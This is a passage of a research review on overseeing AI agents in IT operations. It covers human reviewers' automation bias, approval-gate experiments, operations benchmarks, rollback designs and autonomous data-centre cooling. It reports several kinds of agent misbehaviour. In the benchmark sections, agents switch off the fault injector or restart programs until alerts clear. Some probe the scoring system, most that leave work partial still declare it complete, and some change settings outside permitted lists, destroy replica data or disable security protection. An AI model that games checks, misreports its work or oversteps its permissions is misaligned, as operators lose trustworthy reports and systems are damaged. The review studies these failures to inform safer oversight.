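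Records from live use would be better evidence if they covered agents with permission to act. They should show how many incidents the agent worsened, how long the agent took to page someone after its first wrong action, and how long people then needed to restore the service. Mean time to mitigate is not enough, because an average over hundreds of quick successes can hide one very long outage. A simple comparison of incidents with and without a page would also mislead, because agents page people about the harder cases.

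A controlled test could address that. Engineers would introduce the same unfamiliar faults into copies of a system and randomly choose whether the agent may attempt repairs before paging someone or may only investigate until it has paged. If people restored the service about as quickly after the agent's failed attempts as without them, there would be much less reason for Hochstein's fear. If a few failed repairs accounted for most of the total downtime, Tane's agents should still answer the alerts but need approval for any repair they have not performed successfully before.

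## Experiments on people who supervise automation

An approval gate is worthwhile only if the reviewer stops enough harmful actions, and a company can rely on people when the automation breaks down only if they can take over well. Researchers have measured both abilities. Older experiments mostly tested students on simulators, while in recent ones people review the work of AI agents.

### Taking over after a failure

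Endsley and Kiris (1995) had students make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human expertise. Some students decided alone or with the system's advice, some approved or vetoed its choice, and some left everything to it. Then the system failed, and the students had to decide by themselves.

Students who had worked with more automation were slower to decide after the failure. They also had less situation awareness, meaning a grasp of what is happening and what will probably happen next. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from actively working with information to passively receiving it. Students who kept more control lost much less awareness.

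A meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. It used a rank correlation that equals 1 if performance always improves as automation increases and −1 if it always gets worse. While the automation worked, the average correlation across 16 experiments was 0.51. When it broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand, the average across nine experiments was −0.34. Onnasch and colleagues call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher trees are, the farther they fall.

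Results differed between experiments. The 1995 navigation study found a correlation of −0.84 for performance after the failure. In Endsley and Kaber's experiment with a dynamic control task, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), the correlation was almost zero, and more automation was associated with better awareness.

Onnasch and colleagues also looked for where the loss begins among four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. They placed it between analysing and deciding. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with normal performance rose to 0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it appears to rest on only two experiments, both by the same three researchers, two of whom also worked on the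 meta-analysis. They also added the comparison only after they had the main results.

If the boundary is real, it falls between L1 and L2 on Google's scale, where the engineer stops choosing the remedy and only approves or rejects it. The engineer then gets no practice in choosing, and choosing seemed to be what protected people in these experiments. Onnasch and colleagues advised keeping people involved in both deciding and acting wherever a bad recovery would have serious consequences. They found no intermediate degree of automation without this drawback.

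### Complacency and automation bias

Automation that keeps running but is wrong is harder to notice than a complete breakdown. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on two reasons people fail to catch such errors, complacency and automation bias. Complacency means checking a usually reliable system too little, and it appears mainly when other tasks compete for attention. Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice instead of looking for evidence and weighing it. The review found both problems in experts and novices. Practice alone did not remove complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

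In a summary of this research, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) defines two kinds of error that automation bias causes. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when an engineer approves the rollback of a healthy release. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the machine did not flag, such as a disk that is filling up while the agent reports only on memory. An approval gate can catch errors of commission but not errors of omission, because in those cases the agent proposes nothing for a person to review.

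### How often reviewers stop a harmful action

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of approval prompts on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer received twelve requests, six of them harmful, from an agent that handled email, documents and purchases. In one scenario, a user wants an auditor to receive summary totals only, but instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into the report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know about the copied rows. An infrastructure agent could create the same problem by asking to restart a server whose settings it had changed three steps earlier.

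Each volunteer used one of four screens, with twenty people per screen.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests stopped | Good requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| The exact command | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

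Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Stating the consequence improved the result by 8 points over the log, but the 95 percent interval for the adjusted difference ran from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point loss. When a violation depended on several earlier steps, reviewers did equally badly with the log and the consequence statement, approving 7 of 30 harmful requests in each case.

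Differences of this size can decide whether a gate is worthwhile. Under the invented costs in the urgent rollback example, a reviewer who performed like the first group would save $4,500 but cost about $5,210, while one who performed like the last group would save about $7,580 and cost about $5,330.

Hossain and colleagues also let the monitoring software behind the last screen block actions without asking anyone. For one agent, this cut the share of unsafe effects that were carried out from 43.3 to 5.0 percent, with little loss of legitimate work. The test is not directly comparable with the one on volunteers, but it suggests that software that can trace where data came from should block such actions itself, at least when the user's restriction is explicit.

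In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6 percent of these unrequested actions. Some of the misses reflect leniency more than inattention, since 30 of the 34 allowed the assistant to phone the airport and confirm a flight. Excluding that call, the group blocked about 68 percent. But 12 of the 34 also let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, which nobody had asked it to do.

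The figures were lower for software work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed a visible check, and in two it passed the checks but contained a silent defect. Although the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality, participants found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent.

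When participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of cases. Time spent was a better indicator of success. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Successful reviewers also spent a larger share of that time not typing, probably because they were reading and thinking. A company that measures oversight by counting clicks could therefore rate its best reviewers as its least active.

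A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Dissanayake and colleagues also found that detection rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions performed. Practice could explain some of that rise, but telling reviewers which of their past approvals went wrong is easy enough to try.

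Reviewers can also be too suspicious. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) reports an experiment in which 111 master's students and 14 professionals chose between fixes for security flaws. When participants learned that a language model had written their first choice, they switched to the human-made fix regardless of technical merit. An engineer with this bias would reject more of an agent's good rollbacks without necessarily catching more of the bad ones.

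### Explanations, fewer prompts and forced delays

Many agents show the reviewer a trace, a record of their steps and stated reasons. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how people use these traces to check Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. They ran three studies, each with twelve participants. In the first, one participant used the agent to order a pizza and added garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two.

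The researchers then designed a better display, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked them to the steps. Participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy rose only from 73 to 77 percent, a difference that could be due to chance with twelve participants. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident in the agent's answer than users of the old display. In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer had often justified it by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. These findings are a reason for caution about Google's approach, which shows on-call engineers the agent's reasoning as one of its main safety measures.

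*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five earlier studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem unaided. For a rollback, a link to the memory graph with the release time marked might meet this condition, but four pages of the agent's reasoning would not.

Another common remedy is to ask people for approval less often, which might let them look at each request more closely. In Yan's study, a language model approved eight of the 18 actions, and a second group saw only the other ten, which included all seven unrequested actions. This group approved 46 percent of the unrequested actions, compared with 40 percent in the group that saw all 18.

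A third group set its own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This cut prompts from 18 to about 11, but the group's block rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of the people asked to approve each action. Its members chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan added some people to this group after the initial random assignment, which weakens the comparison. Even so, the result is evidence against the hope that writing a policy makes people stricter. The group's members still felt in control and gave ratings similar to those in the other groups.

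These results don't rule out approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a guard that asks for approval of every action can be less safe than one that rarely asks, because by the three-hundredth routine request the reviewer is approving out of habit. Yan's participants saw at most 18 requests and finished in about eleven minutes. Cutting prompts may well help someone who answers hundreds a week, but these experiments don't show that.

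Forced delays have a more mixed record. They are a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept a machine's answer, often by having them commit to their own first. According to *AI Watchdog*, in single decisions such techniques reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But three of them failed in a study where 373 people judged the risk of psychiatric patients becoming violent. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) notes that forcing often makes a system less pleasant to use and can add delay for no benefit.

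If an outage costs $500 a minute, a forced two-minute delay for thinking costs $1,000 per request. In the rollback example, the reviewer would have to stop an extra 10 percent of harmful actions to offset that cost. A forced delay therefore suits non-urgent deletions far better than urgent repairs. None of the experiments on agents described here tested one, so the size of the benefit is a guess.

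### Google's test of incident hypotheses

Google has tested a language model that helps engineers diagnose real incidents. When an engineer declares an incident, the model searches monitoring data, logs, playbooks and records of similar failures, then gives the engineer one likely cause and steps for checking it. The engineer still makes every decision and carries out the repair, so this is L1 on Google's scale. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that mean time to mitigate fell 10 percent in an A/B test, which compares outcomes with and without a feature.

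This evidence is valuable because the engineers were doing their normal work, and because the gain came from software that analysed incidents but did not make decisions. But the white paper does not report the number of incidents, the length of the test, how Google assigned incidents or engineers to each group, or the margin of error. It also does not report how often the hypotheses were wrong or what happened when they were.

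That last omission matters most. Suppose the hypothesis is right in 80 percent of incidents and shortens them by 20 percent, but is wrong in the rest and lengthens them by 30 percent. If all the incidents would otherwise have lasted equally long, their average duration still falls by 10 percent.

Wrong hypotheses can mislead experienced staff. Engineers at Westermo, a maker of industrial network equipment, tried AI-written reports on failed overnight tests. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) concludes from their feedback that a plausible but incorrect diagnosis could misdirect an investigation. The engineers valued the log evidence in the reports even when they rejected the proposed cause. Google could learn a good deal by giving staff only the evidence for some incidents and the evidence plus a hypothesis for others.

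### From simulators to on-call engineers

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis. Three of the other four used experts on realistic simulations, such as air traffic control. The trade-off looked much the same for experts, though three experiments are too few to reveal a modest difference. More fundamentally, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in complex workplaces, because complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that emerge only in operation. They would rather develop design principles from studies of those workplaces.

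An on-call engineer often has several minutes to read logs before acting, while a pilot may have seconds, so the engineer has more chance to recover lost awareness. But the engineer may not have repaired the service by hand for a year, whereas participants in a simulator have usually just practised the task, and this can make taking over harder for the engineer than it was in the simulations.

The newer experiments probably overstate how alert reviewers would be at work, because the tests contain so many faults. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were harmful, and a third of the agent's solutions in Dissanayake and colleagues' study had silent defects. The rollback example, by contrast, assumes one harmful proposal in fifty. People who rarely meet a fault have less reason to look for one. However, the volunteers lacked a professional's knowledge and had nothing to lose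 by approving, so they may have missed faults that professionals would catch.

*ARGUS* (2026), a case study of an agent that diagnoses Kubernetes failures, interviewed six on-call engineers from one team, who said they verified each command the agent suggested before running it. They were assessing a tool from their own organisation, which may have made their assessments more favourable. They also ran the commands themselves, and they might check less carefully if they only had to click an "approve" button.

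A company can test its own engineers instead of relying on these figures. It can occasionally add a harmful proposal to the review queue, with software set to block it whatever the reviewer decides, and count how many of these proposals the engineers reject.

### Is manual skill still worth preserving?

Bainbridge argued that automation erodes the skills people need when it fails. Papapanagiotou and colleagues reject the usual remedy, writing that as AI takes over routine repairs, it is "counterproductive" to try to preserve manual skills that do not scale. They argue that engineers should instead design guardrails, prepare the data for evaluating agents and govern how agents behave. This is partly because they expect that, with organisations aiming for up to four times as many code changes, people who tried to read every line would tire and start approving by reflex.

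Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, take nearly the opposite view, arguing that supervising agents gradually weakens the abilities that supervision requires. They want companies to rotate reviewers, train them to notice fatigue and set up routines that preserve knowledge of the underlying work. Their position paper draws on research from several fields and includes no new experiment.

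The recovery experiments support Mitchell and colleagues only indirectly. The students in the 1995 navigation study had little time to forget anything, and passivity most likely explains their slow recovery. A company could run repair drills every month and still see slow recoveries if an agent had made all the decisions on the day of the failure. The experiments were also too short to show how much skill an engineer loses over a year.

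Evidence on reviewing is harder to reconcile with Google's position. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners in Python resolved 17 percent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the results suggest that programming skill matters more than experience with AI agents.

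People may also fail to acquire the skill in the first place. *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026) tested novices who inspected software requirements for signs of poor wording. The novices detected these signs less accurately with ChatGPT's help, and those who began with its help learned less from the exercise.

Google's plan also depends on such knowledge. Its engineers test agents against "Golden Data", records of correct repairs that human experts have verified. Someone who has never diagnosed a memory leak is poorly placed to verify the repair for one. Under the white paper's plan, the AI Operator agent also hands an incident to a person when it cannot find the cause or when the situation falls outside its safe limits. The agent will then handle the easy incidents that people might have learned from and leave them the hard ones.

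"Manual skill" covers two abilities. The first is typing the commands that drain a cell or restart forty servers. Google is probably right about this one, because software does it faster and with fewer slips, and an engineer can look up a command. The second is working out what has gone wrong and choosing a remedy, and here the evidence supports keeping people in practice. A team could have engineers diagnose some minor incidents before they see the agent's answer. This would add some minutes to problems where a short delay does little harm, and it would also show how often the engineers and the agent disagree.

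The need is clearest when someone presses Google's Red Button during a catastrophic and complex outage, because engineers then have to restore the service themselves.

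## Tests of AI agents on simulated operations work

An approval gate matters more when an agent often proposes harmful actions. Researchers measure agents' performance using benchmarks, which are sets of test problems scored the same way for every agent. In most benchmarks for operations work, software starts a copy of a cloud service, sends it artificial traffic and injects a fault. The agent then has to detect the failure, locate the faulty component, find the cause and repair it.

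### One problem from fault to score

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents 90 such problems on Kubernetes. One uses a small social network that runs as separate services. The benchmark software installs the network, starts simulated users and gives the user service the wrong port, the number other programs use to reach it. Requests to the user service then fail, and so do the functions that depend on it.

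The agent can query performance figures, search logs, follow a request from service to service and run Kubernetes commands. For example, it might trace a failing request to the user service, notice the wrong port and correct it. In these tests, agents ran about 19 to 28 read-only commands before their first repair attempt. The researchers can also add noise, brief disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as a restarting program or a few lost network packets.

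The agent first submits a written diagnosis. A language model compares it with the known cause by answering nine yes-or-no questions about whether the agent found the right component, described the fault correctly and judged its extent. The diagnosis passes if it scores at least seven ninths. The model agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses.

When the agent reports that the repair is finished, ordinary software checks whether the fault is gone and users' requests succeed. An agent that restarts the user service but leaves the wrong port in place fails this check, even if its diagnosis was correct.

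### How far scores have moved

Two benchmarks from 2025, AIOpsLab and ITBench, let agents act on live test systems, where most of the faults are in applications. AIOpsLab separately scores how well agents detect a fault, locate it, identify its cause and repair it. ITBench has 94 scenarios, 42 of them about reliability and the rest about security, compliance and costs. Its early agents succeeded on 13.8 percent of the reliability tasks, according to *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026). *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the benchmarks' own agents, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, solved 46 percent of AIOpsLab's repair problems and 9 percent of ITBench's.

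Those scores are now out of date. Clark and colleagues moved 34 problems from the two benchmarks into SREGym. Without noise, agents using the early 2026 models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 repaired 67 to 83 percent of them. The comparison is rough because SREGym also closed some loopholes. In the older benchmarks, an agent could find the program that was injecting the fault and switch it off. An agent that just kept restarting programs until the alert cleared also solved eight of 18 ITBench repair problems.

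Newer benchmarks apply stricter tests to repairs. In *InfraBench*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 12 tasks, ranging from restoring a server's power to recovering a database. They checked whether each repair worked, survived a restart and left nothing behind. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) used two open-source business applications and their own chat system. After the agent finishes, their software monitors the service under traffic for three minutes. It also restarts the affected part or triggers the fault again, and checks that the agent changed only permitted settings and left protected data intact.

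| Benchmark | Tasks | What a successful repair requires | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | 48 | Every service is running | 69% of 13 repair problems (GPT-4o) |
| ITBench, reliability part | 42 | The alert has cleared | 50% of 18 repair problems (GPT-4o) |
| SREGym | 90 | The fault is gone and the system is healthy | 78.5% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| InfraBench | 12 | The repair passes every check for its task | 77.8% of attempts (Claude Fable 5) |
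| Incident-Arena | 20 | Recovery lasts, with no forbidden changes | 64.3% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The results for AIOpsLab and ITBench come from Chen and colleagues' 2025 tests. GPT-6 Astra's repairs on Incident-Arena had to pass much stricter checks than those of the older models above it in the table, so its 64 percent score does not mean that it is worse than they are.

Diagnosis scores have also risen. In May 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis and IBM launched a version of ITBench in which agents identify the causes of failures from recorded data. At launch, every leading model scored below 50 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026). By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol led the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, with 56.2 percent. Agents score higher when they name every component that caused a failure and few that did not.

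Unfamiliar failures are still much harder for agents. SREGym includes 13 problems of kinds that the older benchmarks lack, such as disk errors and overloads that sustain themselves. Without noise, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, both diagnosed and repaired the failure in 61 percent of runs on the older problems and 28 percent on the 13 new ones. When a disk intermittently returned read errors, no agent examined the disk, and all blamed the application. In the self-sustaining overloads, a brief disturbance makes requests time out, and retries then keep the service overloaded after the disturbance ends. No agent identified both the retry settings and the shortage of capacity that together caused the failure.

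Tane and Hochstein disagree about this kind of incident, so the drop gives some support to Hochstein's caution. But 13 problems with three runs each give only a rough estimate. Claude Code's score on those problems rose to 49 percent when the researchers added noise, which should have made them harder.

### A correct diagnosis does not guarantee a safe repair

A wrong repair can damage a system, whereas a wrong diagnosis misleads people but leaves the system unchanged. An agent can also repair a system without diagnosing the fault correctly. In Clark and colleagues' tests, agents repaired the system in 68 to 89 percent of runs after a correct diagnosis, depending on the agent and whether there was noise, and in 22 to 62 percent after a wrong one. Sometimes an agent recognised a familiar symptom and applied the usual remedy without understanding the cause. In other runs it saw that the failure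 persisted, formed a new theory and tried again.

Fu and colleagues cite another 2026 evaluation, R2Act, in which 39.5 to 62 percent of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action. A high score on recorded incidents therefore supports using an agent at L1 on Google's scale, where it investigates and people act, but is little evidence of how it would perform at L3. Zhao and colleagues conclude that an agent's authority should increase only when tests at that level show recovery and acceptable side effects.

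In Incident-Arena, agents took a median of 3.3 minutes to make their first correct action. In 1,638 runs the agent carried out every action in the reference solution, but only 59 percent of those runs passed. About half of the failures happened because the agent stopped too early, for instance while a queue was still draining or duplicate records remained. Most of the others failed a safety check, often because the agent kept changing settings after it had fixed the problem. A common mistake was to raise the limit on database connections to a correct value and then raise it again past the permitted maximum.

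Raising models from their lowest to their highest reasoning setting more than doubled the cost per run but increased the pass rate only from 39 to 44 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. In 448 of 1,948 failures, the agent changed a setting outside the task's permitted list. Software that enforced the list would be a cheaper measure and could have blocked these changes. The service would still have needed a repair, but the agent would not have added a second problem.

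Even diagnosis can cause damage. In one InfraBench task, the agent must recover a damaged database from a log of recent writes. Opening the database before copying that log can make the database software discard the records needed for recovery. Thirteen of the 18 configurations made this mistake in at least one attempt. A policy that lets agents read anything without approval would allow this mistake, unless the agent can open only a copy of the database.

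Few benchmarks compare agents with people. DBA-Bench, which Fu and colleagues cite, is an exception. Human database administrators safely repaired 93.4 percent of its test scenarios, compared with 17.9 percent for the best automated system. That gap is specific to databases and the agents tested, but it is a reminder that a score of 64 percent does not by itself show whether an engineer would have done better.

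### Agents that repeat failed steps

An agent's interface also affects its success. Yang and colleagues compared four ways to manage virtual machines on Azure: writing Python code, typing commands, editing a Terraform file that describes the desired system, and clicking through the web portal. The agents used models based on GPT-4, so the differences between interfaces are more useful now than the scores. The table gives each agent's success rate and average number of steps.

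| Interface | Creating machines | Updating them | Monitoring them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 67%, 4.5 steps | 67%, 2 steps | 80%, 1.25 steps |
| Typed commands | 100%, 1.6 steps | 67%, 3 steps | 80%, 1 step |
| Terraform file | 100%, 2 steps | 33%, 5 steps | 40%, 2.5 steps |
| Web portal | 33%, 46 steps | 67%, 20 steps | 100%, 2.75 steps |

The web agent read the portal's displays well but struggled to create several connected machines. After an early wrong step, it often failed repeatedly until it reached the limit of 100 steps. The Terraform agent did better than the others at switching a machine from "standard" to "spot", because Terraform automatically destroys the old machine and creates the new one. This also makes oversight harder, because the agent edits only a single attribute, and an engineer who sees only that edit could approve it without realising that it destroys a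 machine.

Yang and colleagues propose that agents try out a plan in a test account before using it on the real system. They also want software to monitor the agent and return control to the user when the agent is stuck, for example after repeated failures or when the system is in an inconsistent state. A team could require the agent to stop and page an engineer after three failures of the same step.

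Such a threshold catches agents that visibly fail, but many agents report success when they have failed. In Incident-Arena's tasks with several faults, agents carried out only part of the reference solution in 595 runs. They declared the work complete in 549 of those runs, but only 15 of the 595 passed. Handing back control therefore also requires an independent check of the service, because the agent's own report would rarely have triggered a handover.

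### How STRATUS undoes a failed repair

Agents sometimes choose the wrong repair, so designers can try to make repairs reversible. Chen and colleagues' system, STRATUS, divides the work among four agents, with one each to detect failures, diagnose them, carry out repairs, and undo repairs that made things worse. The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access.

STRATUS measures the severity of a failure with a weighted sum:

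**severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service targets + w₃ × unhealthy machines**

The weights are positive numbers, and a complete outage counts as infinitely severe. Before a repair, STRATUS records the state of the system. It then runs a sequence of at most 20 commands and measures the severity again. If the severity is no higher than before, STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise the undo agent reverses them, starting with the latest.

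In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the severity starts at 15. The agent stops a service, installs a faulty version and restarts it, and the severity rises to 24 and then 30. STRATUS then restores the old version, which returns the severity to 15. In another example, moving jobs off a bad machine raises the severity from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9. STRATUS keeps that repair despite the temporary rise because it evaluates the severity only after the whole sequence of actions.

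Chen and colleagues call the resulting condition transactional no-regression. After every completed or reversed repair, the severity is no higher than when STRATUS first detected the failure. Their proof depends on three assumptions:

- Only one agent changes the system at a time.
- An undo restores the recorded state exactly.
- Each sequence has a fixed maximum length.

To support the second assumption, STRATUS blocks actions that it cannot reverse or replaces them with reversible ones. For instance, if the agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves the file to a backup volume instead.

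STRATUS with GPT-4o solved nine of AIOpsLab's 13 repair problems. It solved two when limited to one attempt, and three when it could retry without undoing earlier attempts. Undo made retries useful because each one started from the original failure instead of the state left by the last attempt. However, the repairs were slow, averaging 812 seconds compared with 73 for a single attempt, and the test had few problems. STRATUS's result on ITBench is even weaker evidence, because it solved nine of 18 problems but in eight problems took advantage of faults that disappeared when a program restarted.

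Clark and colleagues later ran STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SREGym. Without noise, it had the highest repair rate, 78.5 percent. With noise, its rate fell to 61.1 percent, while Claude Code stayed at about 76 percent. STRATUS may have dropped because an unrelated alert during a repair raises the measured severity and leads it to undo a repair that was working.

### What no undo can cover

The guarantee applies to the severity that other agents see between repairs, but customers also experience what happens during a repair. When the faulty version raises the severity from 15 to 30, some shoppers cannot pay, and restoring the old version does not bring back their orders. An undo also cannot recall an email, a bank transfer or private data that the agent has sent to another company. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that application data and interactions with outside systems may need more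 elaborate compensating actions than a return to the earlier state.

Undoing an agent's step can also lose later work that depends on it. Suppose an agent moves the shop's orders to a new database, customers place 300 more, and the agent then discovers a mistake. Restoring the old database would lose the 300 orders. *DART* (2026), which studies rollback for agents that use software tools, concludes that saved checkpoints are necessary but not sufficient when the system has to preserve later work. Its method checks whether a rollback is acceptable before allowing it.

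STRATUS also has no protection against changes that another person or program makes to the system during a repair. Engineers, automatic scaling and several agents may all change a production service at once, and restoring an earlier state could erase a change that one of them has just made. Finally, the severity formula counts only what monitoring detects. If a repair clears an alert but silently corrupts old invoices, the severity falls and STRATUS keeps the changes. Detecting this damage requires separate checks on the data.

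### From a success rate to a number of failures

Benchmarks make operations work look safer than it is. Someone chose each fault and knew how to repair it. The system is small, and mistakes do not affect real customers. Before each new attempt, a fresh copy replaces whatever the agent damaged. In nearly every live benchmark, every repair task contains a real fault, so the scores do not measure how often an agent would "repair" a healthy service because of a faulty sensor.

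Average scores also don't show an agent's worst actions. Gao and colleagues examined 16,511 commands from InfraBench runs and flagged 27. Most of the 27 were attempts to look at the scoring system, but three destroyed files and two switched off security protection. The destroyed files included a database's live replica data, a loss that in a real company could outweigh hundreds of successful repairs. One of the three destructive commands came from the configuration with the second-highest average score. At the same rate, an agent running 100,000 commands a month would issue about 30 that destroyed files or disabled security. Gao and colleagues caution that their counts are not a calibrated risk rate, and their review may have missed some commands.

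If an agent takes n actions and each succeeds with probability s, the expected number of failures is n × (1 − s). If the failures are independent, the chance of having none is sⁿ. For an agent that takes 200 unsupervised actions a day, n is 6,000 over a 30-day month.

| Success rate per action | Expected failures a month | Chance of a month without failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 600 | Practically zero |
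| 99% | 60 | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 6 | 0.25% |
| 99.99% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 99.999% | 0.06 | 94% |

Real failures may cluster, for example when an agent makes the same mistake on forty identical servers. Clustering doesn't change the expected number of failures, but it makes a failure-free month more likely, and months with failures have more of them on average.

Six failures a month do not by themselves justify an approval gate. If a review costs $50, as in the earlier rollback example, checking all 6,000 actions costs $300,000, not counting the cost of delays. Even if reviewers prevented every failure, the reviews would pay for themselves only if the average failure cost more than $50,000.

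For a 95 percent chance of a month without failure, the agent would need a failure rate of about one in 117,000 actions. To show with 95 percent confidence that the agent had reached that rate, a company would have to observe about 350,000 independent actions without a failure. Incident-Arena's entire evaluation had 3,000 runs, spread over ten models. A company could collect 350,000 observations of a narrow, frequent action such as restarting a server, but never of repairs to failures that occur once a year.

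## Automatic controllers for capacity and cooling in live use

Thermostats and programs that add servers when traffic rises make the same narrow decision hundreds of times a day, and they have long done so without anyone approving each step. Newer controllers learn from data instead of following rules that an engineer can read in full, yet Google and Meta let them act without approval in live data centres.

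### From recommendations to direct control at Google

Pumps, cooling towers and chillers (large refrigeration machines) remove heat from a data centre's servers. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for this equipment. *DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the system's neural networks, which learned from past readings from thousands of sensors to predict how efficiently the building would use energy. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the system could avoid settings that would break operating limits. Operators vetted and applied the recommendations, which corresponds to L1 on Google's later scale.

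The recommendations cut cooling energy at a live site by up to 40 percent. Evans and Gao support this figure with a graph of one typical test day, during which the team switched the recommendations on and off.

Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report what operators thought of the system. It had taught them some new practices, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but applying its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether software could achieve similar savings by itself. By August 2018 it was controlling the cooling directly at several data centres, in a cycle that repeats every five minutes:

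1. The AI system, which runs in Google's cloud, takes a snapshot of the cooling plant from thousands of sensors.
2. Its neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature.
3. It discards combinations whose effects it cannot predict confidently and those that would break the operators' safety limits.
4. It sends the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use to the data centre.
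5. The data centre's own control system checks the instructions against a separate set of limits, then applies them.

The cloud system and the data centre stay in constant contact, and software monitors the plant for limit violations. If the AI violates a limit, control passes automatically to a neutral state, gradually to avoid sudden changes. Operators can also exit AI control at any time, and their commands override the AI's. The plant then returns to conventional rules.

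The local check protects the plant from errors in the cloud software, but not from a faulty thermometer that both systems read. Gamble and Gao don't report how often the automatic fallback was needed or how often operators took over, so it is hard to judge how much the plant relies on the safeguards.

An approval gate would be impractical here. A five-minute cycle produces 288 decisions a day, which would cost $14,400 to review at the $50 per review assumed earlier. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each decision would do nothing else, and would approve each one just as newer readings arrived. Google instead reduced the risk by restricting the AI to a narrower range of settings than the plant allows, and accepted smaller energy savings.

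### How much energy did it save?

Gamble and Gao report that the electrical power needed per ton of cooling was 12 percent lower when autonomous control began and about 30 percent lower nine months later. A ton of cooling equals about 3.5 kilowatts of heat removed. They attribute the improvement to additional training data, which grew from roughly 12 million to over 80 million examples during this period.

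The gain is measured against the plants' performance before AI control, so new equipment, milder weather or better maintenance could explain part of it. The published curve averages the preceding twelve months, which evens out some seasonal variation, but nine months after the launch it must either include time before the launch or cover less than a year. The 30 percent figure and the 40 percent figure from 2016 use different measures, so comparing them does not show whether direct control saved more or less than recommendations.

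*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports a later test that gives a better estimate of how much energy this kind of software can save. The researchers used an algorithm similar to Google's at a university and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. In reinforcement learning, software learns from the results of its actions which ones earn the most reward, and here it was rewarded for using less energy. The AI and a conventional controller ran each cooling plant on alternate days for three months. The researchers ignored the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The AI used 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other than the conventional controller, which engineers had already tuned for the project.

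### Uncertainty and limits in practice

Luo and colleagues also show how an uncertainty rule can work. Every five minutes, their software generates up to 100,000 permitted combinations of settings. Several neural networks, trained on the same data in different orders, predict the consequences of each. If the networks disagree, the prediction is uncertain. The software keeps a combination only if

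**average prediction + α × spread of the predictions ≤ limit**

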